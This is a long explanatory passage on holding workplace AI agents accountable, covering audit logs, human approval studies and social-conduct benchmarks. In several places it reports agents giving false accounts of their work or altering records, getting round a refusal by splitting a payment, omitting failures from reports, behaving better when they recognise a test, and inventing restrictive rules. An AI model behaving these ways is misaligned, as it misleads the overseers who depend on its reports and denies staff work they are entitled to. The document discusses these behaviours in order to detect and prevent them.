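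3. Tom asks the payment agent, which reports a payment of 580 euros after an approval for that amount.
4. Tom asks the intake agent, which returns the invoice, the two lines it added and the total.
5. Tom reports to the auditor that the error arose in reading the invoice, that his approval did not catch it, and that the payment matched the approval.

Baldoni and colleagues call the route from the auditor through Tom to the intake agent a *feedback chain*. They prove that such a chain exists for every part of the workflow if someone is responsible for every step and the agreements form a proper tree. The auditor then always has someone to ask, but the answers may be false.

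Baldoni and colleagues formally define an account as a sequence of task-relevant events. After each event, one works out what remains of the workflow. After `read`, the remainder is `approve · pay`. If `pay` comes next, the remainder is 0, which means the workflow can no longer finish correctly, and the account shows a failure. But in Ravi's case all three events occurred in the right order, so a list of their names doesn't show the failure. It appears only when someone compares the invoice with the total and reclassifies the first event as a misreading. Baldoni and colleagues let the parties agree on a template for what an account must contain, and here the template should require the invoice lines as well as the total.

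The method lets someone ask about a later step only once the earlier steps have happened. Taken literally, this would stop Tom from asking the payment agent about a payment that skipped his approval, which is when he would most need to ask. For audits, the company should let him ask as soon as the claim exists.

These accounts are mainly meant to help repair failures. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes an agent that cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, but if it reports the obstacle, someone else can deal with it. In the paper's designs, each failure that the designers foresee therefore has a recovery task and someone responsible for it. For Ravi's claim, the finance department would recover 290 euros and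 correct how the intake agent reads invoices.

### Whose idea was it?

An accurate account of what an agent did may not show who wanted it done. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes an agent called Liv, which Borges built and added to nine group chats with his friends. When Liv posted something, the others could not tell whether Borges had just asked for it, Liv was following a standing instruction, or Liv was acting on its own initiative. When Borges told one group that Liv had organised lunches "completely independently", Liv answered that he had given it a credit card and access to his email.

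The evidence consists of one builder's observations over two months and 12 group members' answers to an online questionnaire. Nobody tested whether the members could tell the three cases apart, and the group was made up of friends arranging lunch, not people at work. But the problem comes from the medium itself, because each case produces the same kind of message from the same contact.

Who is answerable for the reminder to Tom differs across the three cases. If a standing instruction told the agent to chase approvals in the team's channel, whoever wrote the instruction should explain why. If a clerk asked the agent to post the reminder that afternoon, Tom should talk to the clerk. If neither happened, the company has to answer for leaving the choice to the agent. Borges and Gill call for a record of which case applied that the people affected can understand.

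The software around the agent can easily record what started each run, such as a timer or a message from a named employee. It is harder to establish whether the instruction covered everything the agent did. Suppose a timer starts a run and the agent, which was told to "follow up", posts a reminder in the team's channel. The instruction may have covered the reminder, but nobody mentioned the channel. The company should store the exact instruction next to the action and treat anything the instruction didn't specify as the agent's choice.

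A log should also store how the agent established who was giving the instruction. One of Borges's friends posed as him to get Liv to act, and Liv detected this only by comparing the message's metadata with the claimed identity. Without that check, a log might have attributed the friend's request to Borges.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log helps settle a dispute only if people can tell whether someone has changed it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that records the actions of AI agents on a personal computer. PunkGo adapts a technique that already protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

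The technique relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short string computed from some data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash. PunkGo computes a hash for every log entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the *root*, is left. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the calculation is:

```
root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
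```

If someone alters the third entry, h3 and the root both change, so anyone who kept the old root can detect the alteration. Proving that the third entry belongs to the log requires only the entry, h4, H(h1, h2) and the root. The proof grows slowly with the log, reaching 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for 10,000 entries. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's. In one test, Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, and the check against the original root failed.

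An administrator with full control of the computer could still edit the log and rebuild the whole tree with a new root. PunkGo does not defend against this. To address it, the company could send each day's root to its external auditor and the staff's representatives, so that people outside its control hold the old roots.

However, an intact log does not show that an action was proper, or even that it took place as described. PunkGo records what an agent claims to have done without checking the claim. If the intake agent wrongly enters 580 euros for Ravi's hotel, the log will preserve that amount. PunkGo also leaves out actions that it refuses. If an agent tried to open the salary files fifty times and was refused each time, the log would not show it, although a reviewer would want to know. Zhang chose this deliberately and suggests logging refusals as an option.

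In 2026, some agents gave false accounts of what they had done or, as Simon (2026) recounts in *The Crowd in the Machine*, tried to alter the records. Organisations should therefore check an agent's report against independent evidence, such as the bank's record of a payment or the hotel's confirmation of a price, and the agent should not be able to edit or delete its own log.

### The privacy of the people in the record

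A detailed record of what the agent does also records what the staff do. Clara's receipts show where she slept and perhaps whom she had dinner with. The times of Tom's approvals show when he works. If the company keeps these records to hold its agent accountable, it can also use them to watch its staff.

Borges and Gill argue that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process what people write. A woman in one of the chats shared a photo of her baby and was hurt when the agent, Liv, did not react. She had agreed to have Liv in the group, but nobody had told her that Liv would process the photo and could keep information from it in a store that Borges owned. Employees who need their money back cannot freely refuse consent, so the company should limit what it keeps.

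The company can store the log separately from the agent's working memory. Liv pointed out in a message that notes from a private chat could leak if a group session loaded the same file. The company can also record who opens the log, and forbid managers' superiors from using approval times to assess them. It cannot know in advance which claims will be disputed, so a reasonable compromise would be to keep the full trace for as long as people normally take to complain, and after that only the amount, the dates, the approval and the rule applied.

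Deleting entries conflicts with a log designed to make every change visible. Zhang proposes encrypting the entries about each person with a separate key and destroying that key when the data should be deleted. The hashes cover the encrypted text, so the root still matches even though nobody can read the entries. PunkGo does not yet do this. Deletion can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. Clara may need the record to prove that the agent promised her the money by Friday, so the company should let her take a copy before deleting it.

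### What an approval establishes

Many organisations also rely on a person to check the agent's work, often before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, as Tom does with large claims. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in when something unusual happens. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. According to the book, a person cannot approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. Checking the expenses agent's 300 daily messages at two minutes each would take ten hours.

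An approval shows that someone with the authority to object saw certain information and did not object. Tom's approval of Ravi's claim satisfied W2, the rule on large payments, but the company still lost 290 euros. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. Workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps can weaken human review.

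Review can prevent errors only if the reviewer has enough time, knows the subject, sees the relevant information and can refuse. The first two conditions have some experimental support. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks detected in another third, and contained an error that they missed in the rest. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

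Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a result is correct. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the experiment does not show that participants would have found the errors they missed if they had spent five more minutes looking.

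More skilled programmers also resolved more of these errors. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests the company would do better to choose reviewers who know hotel invoices than reviewers who know the software.

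A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but not for long. When an error that the checks missed came directly after a task with failed checks, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that difference.

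### Why people approve too much

The third condition, information, often fails because the approval request leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, it might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do. Tom had a similar problem when he saw a total without the invoice lines behind it.

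People also take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long series of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, so it does not prove that staff trust the agent.

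Clear information alone does not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

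Yan compared three designs:

| | Requests per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People were not stricter when they received fewer requests. In the third design, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions that came up. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

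The study probably exaggerates how often people would approve something they should refuse. No real money or messages were at stake, and some of the extra actions were sensible, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people in the first group allowed. People who supervise their own assistant may also extend its task if they like the idea, whereas Tom can approve only what the company has authorised him to. The comparison with the third group is less certain than the other comparison, because Yan assigned later recruits only to that group.

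*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting a wrong recommendation *over-reliance* and rejecting a correct one *under-reliance*. A company has to measure both, since a manager who refused every claim would never approve a wrong one but would reject all the correct ones. Yan's first group showed little under-reliance, letting 94 percent of the necessary actions go ahead.

There is less research on the fourth condition, the power to refuse. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes a software executive who expects employees with a long queue of unexplained recommendations to click through it and then take the blame. The article concludes that employees must be able to investigate a case and say no "without having to fight the workflow". Tom has little power to refuse if every refusal requires a written report, or if his director asks why his team's claims are always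 late. A refusal must also bind the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when someone denies a request. If Tom rejects a payment of 580 euros, the agent must not split it into two payments of 290.

Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks or from what people say about their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises the field for producing many frameworks and laboratory studies but little research on how people oversee agents in their jobs.

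### How workers check what they must defend

People may check more carefully when they have to defend the result to someone else. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, most of whom dealt directly with clients. The workers found it easy to get a draft from a chatbot but harder to make it safe to send. The researchers call this checking and repair *release work*.

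At a law firm, a librarian checked with the official gazette and the government printers whether parliament had changed a law. A partner told colleagues to use AI only as a starting point and then go back to the statutes. A sales manager followed the links a chatbot had given as its sources and found that they did not exist. The answer seemed right, but the manager had to find other sources to support its claims. A consultant gave the same question to three chatbots and compared the answers. Comparing chatbots is the weakest of these checks, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

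Some workers also decided what they would not delegate. The head of research at a printing company welcomed AI analysis but kept all financial decisions. A trainer in the power industry advised against using AI outside one's own expertise, because "you cannot review it".

The interviews took place between July and October 2023, when the tools wrote drafts and did not act for their users. Nobody measured how many errors the checks caught. Still, unlike the reviewers in the experiments, these workers knew their field, could consult sources outside the chatbot, and controlled what went to the client. If an agent sends its own messages, workers lose that control unless the company requires their approval before sending.

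### Testing the reviewer

An adviser quoted by ITPro suspects that people are rubber-stamping an AI's proposals when they approve 99 percent of them. Such a high approval rate is a useful warning sign, but it can mislead. If 99 percent of the proposals are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them, and so might someone who rejects one in a hundred at random.

The company can distinguish the two by adding claims with known errors to the queue. Suppose it adds 40 over a few months and the managers catch 16. The detection rate is 40 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 55 percent. At a 40 percent rate, managers would miss about 60 of every 100 errors in the agent's claims they review. The company should tell staff that it runs this test, but not which claims are false, so that the test doesn't feel like a trap. The accounting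 system must block payment of the false claims so that the company doesn't lose money on them.

### Audit as a ritual

During the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the quality of its work. Organisations respond by producing whatever the auditors can check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people but may reveal little about what happens.

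The expenses agent makes such a ritual very easy. Its log can contain an approval for every large claim, with the manager's name and the time, and an auditor can confirm all of them in a minute. The company would pass this audit even if no manager had opened an invoice all year. The company might then add a second approval for reassurance, and both managers might click "approve" without reading because each relies on the other.

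A good reply to Power is that even a routine audit can deter and teach. If an employee inflates 20 claims and auditors check a random 5 percent of all claims, the auditors have a 64 percent chance of examining at least one of the inflated ones. An agent has no job to lose, but the people who submit claims, approve them and write the agent's instructions do. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whom Cranefield and Oren quote, says that a public process teaches others in similar positions what people expect of them. Managers who hear that the auditor asked Tom about the invoice are more likely to open the next invoice themselves.

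People can also learn the wrong lesson from being held to account. Cranefield and Oren cite research by James March and Johan Olsen, which found that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. A manager who has been through one audit may start to refuse every expense claim with an unusual receipt, and honest employees will wait longer for their money.

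The reply to Power works only if the auditor can find something that is not already in the paperwork. For some audits, the company could therefore have the auditor choose twenty payments, ask the hotels what they charged and the employees what happened, and only then compare the answers with the log. In Ravi's case, the log contains three matching entries for 580 euros, but a call to the hotel would show that it charged 290.

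## Testing social conduct in simulations and workplaces

Before an agent writes to the whole staff, the company can run an *interactive test* to see how it treats people. In this test, the agent deals with someone who responds to what it writes. If its first message is rude, it may get an angry reply that it then has to handle. A written question such as "Tom has not replied, what do you do?" stays the same whatever the agent writes.

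An interactive test needs a scenario, someone to play the people in it, a policy for the agent to follow and a scoring rule. In one scenario for the expenses agent, Clara has claimed 620 euros, Tom's calendar shows that he is on leave, and his deputy is at work. A clerk or a second language model plays the deputy and follows instructions that the agent can't see, such as approving the claim only after seeing the hotel invoice. The agent has the company's written rules and works on a copy of the accounting system. At the end, a program checks whether the claim was approved and paid, and who received messages that mention Clara.

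### Mei Davis and the water bottle

The best-known test of this kind, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), is set in customer service. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, with GPT-4 playing the customers. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she will accept whichever saves her more, but she wants to know how much each would save. GPT-4 is also instructed to play her as sad, in debt and very brief.

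The agent passes if the shop's database ends up showing the bottle as returned, with nothing else changed, and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. The researchers wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, which lets a program score the result without anyone judging the conversation.

This scoring rule is fast and objective, but it misses a lot. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can return the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. It could also lecture her about her debts and pass. The company's accounting system would look the same whether the agent reminded Tom privately or publicly.

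### Eight times in a row

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also measured how consistently an agent completes the same task, using *pass^k*, the chance that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 percent.

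The estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50 percent.

Programmers often use a more generous measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits code because a programmer can run all the attempts and keep the one that works, but Clara can't choose the best of eight replies to her claim.

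The figure of 43 percent also assumes that every task is equally hard. If GPT-4o had succeeded on each shop task 61 percent of the time, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent. The measured value was about 25 percent, so it must have handled some tasks almost perfectly and failed others nearly every time. Suppose one agent mishandles a random tenth of all claims, and another always mishandles the tenth that are in a foreign currency. The second agent looks far more reliable, with a pass^8 of 90 percent, but the same few employees will have trouble with every claim they make. The company should therefore look at which tasks fail as well as the score.

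### Where the successors stand

In June 2025 Barres and colleagues released τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer also has tools. An agent helping with a faulty phone, for example, may have to talk the customer through a fix. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 first on these telecom tasks with 99.3 percent, so the tasks can no longer separate the best models. Models have more room to improve on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.1 led with 80.0 percent on 20 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, which mainly compares the companies that host each model.

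Sierra, which also made the original benchmark, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. It adds a simulated bank, where the agent must search 698 internal documents for the right procedure. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 percent of the tasks. Giving the models the exact documents they needed raised the best result only to 40 percent, so finding the procedure was only part of the difficulty. The best score has since roughly doubled. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3 percent, narrowly ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

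The same release adds telephone calls, with simulated callers who have accents, interrupt and call from noisy places. Voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85 percent for the best text agents. One misheard letter in a name or email address often stopped the agent from identifying the caller, and every later step then failed.

Sierra also corrected many of the older tasks. Some had listed the wrong actions as correct, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed them. Older scores therefore partly reflect errors in the test.

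Nearly all these tasks reward the agent for giving customers what they are entitled to. *FraudBench* (2026) instead covers calls from fraudsters, which the agent may have to refuse or pass to a person. Neither kind of test measures whether the agent was considerate or noticed a custom that nobody had told it about.

### A newcomer in a café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents pick up unstated norms. The agent is a newcomer to a simulated café, a grid of squares it shares with five to nine scripted characters. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a door. A hidden norm applies to everyone. The agent can break it, but anyone who does gets a red X that everyone can see for one step.

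The 50 norms are of four kinds. Access norms concern places, such as a door that nobody may use. Procedure norms concern how people move, such as only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, which may bend or zigzag. Allocation norms divide things up between groups. For example, people in orange shirts may have to leave by the left door and people in green shirts by the bottom one. The researchers deliberately made the norms arbitrary so that a model could not know them from its training.

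The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees where the others are, what they did and who received an X. It then moves or waits, and writes down what it believes the norm is. At least one of the scripted characters ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. After 200 steps, the researchers keep the newcomer's last stated belief unchanged and test the newcomer on new tasks, three in the same café and three in a different place, such as a bank or a library. In each test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm.

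*Task success* is the share of goals the agent reaches. *Joint success* requires it to reach both goals without a single violation.

| | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, best of four small models | 49.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
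| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Route planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The route planner reached every goal but broke the norm every time, so task success alone is misleading. The human figure of 88 percent is based on the best result for each norm, so an average person may well do worse. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random half of the set, and Li and colleagues used the best results because they only wanted to confirm that people can solve the tasks.

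GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm. Most of its failures without being told therefore came from not working out the norm, rather than from being unable to follow it. Even when told, it failed about one test in eleven. The researchers tested only this model both ways, so other models may differ.

### What the models missed

The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their stated beliefs improved most after they received an X, less after someone else did, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol's stated belief was that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a person from another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished over the next 56 steps, but revised the belief only when it received an X for a move of its own. Human participants said they relied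 mostly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

The way the researchers set up the agent's memory may partly explain this. The agent could see only the last ten steps, plus a few older ones in which someone received an X, so correct behaviour dropped out of view sooner than violations did. But about 30 of the 173 moves would have been visible at any one time, which should have been enough to raise doubts.

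Models also invented rules. Li and colleagues found that 43 percent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs had no basis in the actual norm. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added a prescribed exit route and areas to keep clear of. An office agent that invents rules this way might stop writing to people about late receipts altogether because one person once objected.

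Training helped only a little. After training, a small model that had never succeeded before had a 13.7 percent success rate on norms it had not seen, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

An office is easier than the café in that U1, the custom of raising late approvals in private, is a familiar courtesy that a model could guess from its training. It is harder in that the agent gets no red X when it breaks a custom. Tom may say nothing, or complain a week later to somebody else, and several customs apply at the same time. The company would do better to tell the agent about U1 than to hope that it notices. However, U1 is harder to write down than a NormGym norm, which fits exactly into one sentence. The first written version of U1 left out Tom's deputy.

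A study with real people also supports stating the norm. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a driver both want to cross a junction first. They derived three principles of good coordination from 3,456 rounds: make the outcome predictable early, have one side yield when the other claims priority, and respect whoever has the advantage. Five language models coordinated better when their prompts included these principles. Telling the models to infer the other player's intentions did not reliably help, and telling them to avoid risk made them too timid.

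The researchers tested the five models against recordings of people, who therefore could not react to what a model did. For live games, they built a faster program based on the same principles. It scored almost four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43 percent more than pairs of people. The result may not apply to conversations, because the players could only speed up or slow down.

### What the agent leaves out

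An agent can follow every rule in a test and still fail to tell anyone that something went wrong. Suppose Clara submits two expense claims and the agent can't open the invoice for one of them. It pays the other and writes, "Your expenses have been processed." The agent has made no forbidden payment, but Clara doesn't know that she needs to send the invoice again. Omissions like this weaken accountability, because people can't ask for an explanation of something they don't know about.

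A test that only counts improper actions would give a perfect score to an agent whose only fault is leaving a problem out of its report. To catch the omission, a tester can plant an obstacle, such as a damaged file, and check whether the agent's report mentions it. This is easier in a simulation than in real work because the tester knows exactly what went wrong.

### Which part produced the good conduct?

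De Vos and colleagues, who proposed social agentic systems, raised this problem for their own design. In their seminar report, the agent has a separate component that stores norms and commitments. The component might check what the language model writes before anyone else sees it, or add instructions to the model's prompt beforehand. If the resulting message is appropriate, the component may have corrected a bad draft, or the model may have written a good one. Comparing inputs with final outputs, as most benchmarks do, can't distinguish these cases. A company using the agent needs to know which happened, because it may later replace the language model and keep the component.

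To find out, it can remove components and repeat the test. Suppose the expenses agent has two safeguards for U1. One is a sentence in its prompt, and the other is a checker that reviews each draft. The company runs the same 200 late approvals with every combination, and experienced clerks judge the messages. These invented figures show how many they might accept:

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
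|---|---|---|
| U1 not in the prompt | 140 (70%) | 180 (90%) |
| U1 in the prompt | 176 (88%) | 184 (92%) |

The checker raises acceptance by 20 points when the prompt lacks the sentence but by only 4 points when the prompt includes it, because the two safeguards mostly prevent the same mistakes. If the company only removed the checker from the full system, it would see the 4-point drop and the checker would seem nearly useless. The company has to test all four combinations to see the overlap, and it should run each one several times because a language model's answers vary.

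The company can also learn from the drafts. In the bottom row, the checker might have corrected 12 bad messages and spoiled 4 good ones, for a net gain of 8. Perhaps it blocked messages to a deputy because the rule mentions only "the person concerned", wording the company could easily fix. If a component works through the prompt, the company has no earlier draft to inspect and can only compare runs with and without the component.

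NormGym made a similar comparison. It told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm instead of requiring the model to infer it, and left the rest of the task unchanged.

### Simulated people

All the results with simulated customers depend on how closely those customers resemble people. Some researchers have used τ-bench to check this. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), people played customers with tasks such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then rated the agent. The researchers measured how far these people's behaviour differed from that of simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users in its subtitle as "unreliable proxies" for human users in tests of agents.

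The wider field of social simulation has the same difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. Many relied only on whether someone found the behaviour believable, and even the most rigorous did not adequately show that the simulation was accurate enough for its purpose. A simulated Tom could write a believable angry message about something that would not bother the real Tom.

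Larooij and Törnberg also warn that models tend to portray groups of people as exaggerated stereotypes. In a simulation of Reddit that they reviewed, an early like or dislike influenced later simulated users more strongly than it influences people. A simulated team might therefore appear unanimous that a reminder was fine, or outrageous, because its first member thought so.

Human actors are also imperfect substitutes, since an actor playing Clara isn't really waiting for 620 euros. How much this matters depends on what is being tested. A simulated Tom is good enough for checking whether a reminder went to him alone, but not for finding out whether a public one would humiliate him. The company could give 50 of its scenarios to real managers and check whether their reactions match the simulated ones before relying on the simulation for the rest.

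### Judges and cultures

A program can check a database or a list of recipients, but deciding whether a message was tactful takes judgment. Researchers often use another language model to make that judgment. When misconduct is rare, most of the cases the model reports can be false alarms even if its error rate is low, as with the monitors discussed earlier.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, to rate how accurately each model had described the hidden norm. They then asked 30 people whether they agreed with a sample of 300 ratings. The participants agreed with 70 percent, disagreed with 14 percent and were neutral about the rest. They saw the model's rating and its reasons before they answered, which may have influenced them. The joint success scores don't have this weakness, because a program determined whether the agent had broken the norm. A company that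 uses a model as a judge should first have its clerks rate a sample of messages without seeing the model's ratings.

Staff may also disagree about what is acceptable. A public reminder could be normal in the São Paulo office but insulting in Utrecht, or acceptable to engineers but not to accountants. If 95 percent of staff accept the agent's messages, the other 5 percent might be most of one small team, so the company should report results for each team as well as the average.

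Simulated groups can hide such differences. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known fairness experiment, using groups of AI agents instead of people. In the original, people had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew how much they would earn. Both human and AI groups preferred to maximise overall income while guaranteeing a minimum to the worst off, but the AI groups chose this principle much more uniformly than the human groups. The agents' judgments also changed with the language model and with the language in which the researchers described each agent's character.

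A company that asked a simulated panel whether its reminders were fair could therefore get a different answer if it translated the panel's instructions. Deck and colleagues also caution against treating human agreement as proof that a judgment is right. People can agree on a wrong judgment, as the clerks who made the cleaners wait would have.

### When the model recognises the test

Tests are also a poor guide to an agent's conduct if it behaves differently when it recognises them. Suppose an agent recognises 30 percent of a company's tests and behaves perfectly in those, but handles only 80 percent of the others well. Its score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80, or 86 percent. At work, if it never mistakes a real situation for a test, it handles 80 percent of situations well. If it became better at recognising tests, its score could rise without any improvement in how it treats people.

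An agent can easily recognise a test that has invented names, spotless documents and a crisis in every scenario. To make the test more realistic, the company could replay past claims in a copy of its own systems, replacing the personal details but keeping the usual typing errors and irrelevant messages. It could also compare the agent's conduct in artificial and realistic versions of the same case. If the agent writes privately to managers in the artificial version but posts publicly in the realistic one, the company should not rely on the test score. The agent may mention a test in its written reasoning, but it may also recognise one without mentioning it.

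A simpler problem arises when the agent has already seen the answers. Princeton had to discard one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of example behaviour included tasks from the test. Keeping tasks secret reduces this risk, and Artificial Analysis recently added a test of office workflows with private tasks. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for the kinds of mistakes Sierra had to correct.

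### A testbed for accountability

The tests described so far end when the task does. Cranefield and Oren propose a simulated environment, or testbed, for what comes afterwards, when something has gone wrong and one party demands an explanation. It could be based on their earthquake story or a similarly complex task. Researchers would first test one skill at a time, with scripts in place of the others. They suggest four:

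- **Account soundness:** can an agent tell whether an account properly explains what happened?
- **Model alignment:** can either side tell from an account that the other sees the situation differently, and find the difference?
- **Choice of remedy:** can an agent predict what a sanction or remedy will do, both to the party that receives it and to others who hear about it?
- **Accountability initiation:** can an agent decide when a failure is worth an inquiry?

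Ravi's hotel case would make a good test of account soundness. The tester plants the same error, so the agent records 580 euros for a 290-euro stay. One account is that the hotel charged 580 euros, and another is that the agent added two lines of the invoice together. A competent accountee should reject the first and accept the second. The tester can score this judgment because they know the cause, which in a real dispute someone would have to establish first.

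The model alignment test could use a claim that the agent considers incomplete and Clara considers complete. They could keep disagreeing about the two-day deadline until one of them notices that they are counting from different days. The tester could also test the decision to start an inquiry by varying the delay and its consequences. One answer that is an hour late probably doesn't justify an inquiry, but ten such answers to the same employee might.

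Cranefield and Oren would then run the whole process within one organisation. At first the environment would be predictable and need little coordination. It would gradually become more complex, while the organisation's goals, values and norms also changed. The agents would have to use what they learned from each inquiry to keep performing well. Comparing this organisation with an otherwise identical one in which nobody demands accounts would show whether accountability caused any improvement.

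Nobody has built this testbed yet, and the hardest part would be testing how remedies affect people. A simulation can show that an apology to Tom costs nothing and delays no payments, but not whether he would accept it.

### From single tests to months at work

Participants in the June 2026 Dagstuhl seminar concluded that existing benchmarks capture only part of social intelligence. According to the Lamarr Institute, they called for evaluations with more realistic settings, more interaction between people and the system, and longer follow-up. They also wanted evaluations to measure effects on people, including their trust, learning, collaboration, autonomy and wellbeing.

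Some effects appear only after weeks. In the Team Agent study described earlier, colleagues stopped answering requests for help once the agent had reacted to them. A test of a single conversation would have shown that the agent reacted promptly, but not that colleagues then stopped answering. Trust also has to be measured over time. If managers approve claims faster after three months, they may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may have stopped opening the invoices. The company can find out by planting errors in some claims and counting how many the managers catch.

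The company could run a randomised trial to find out whether the agent caused such changes. If it has 20 teams of 10 people, it could draw lots to choose 10 teams whose claims the agent will handle, while clerks keep handling the other teams' claims. It should assign whole teams because colleagues share a channel and a manager. If the agent dealt with only half of Tom's team, the other half would still read its reminders, and Tom would still answer its requests.

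The price of this design is that 200 people provide less information than they seem to. Members of a team tend to resemble one another, since one bad reminder can upset all ten. The *intra-team correlation* measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between teams. With *n* people in teams of *m* and a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of participants is:

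*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105. Suppose people rate how respectfully they were treated on a seven-point scale, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The company would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 points between the two groups. With 200 independent people, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points.

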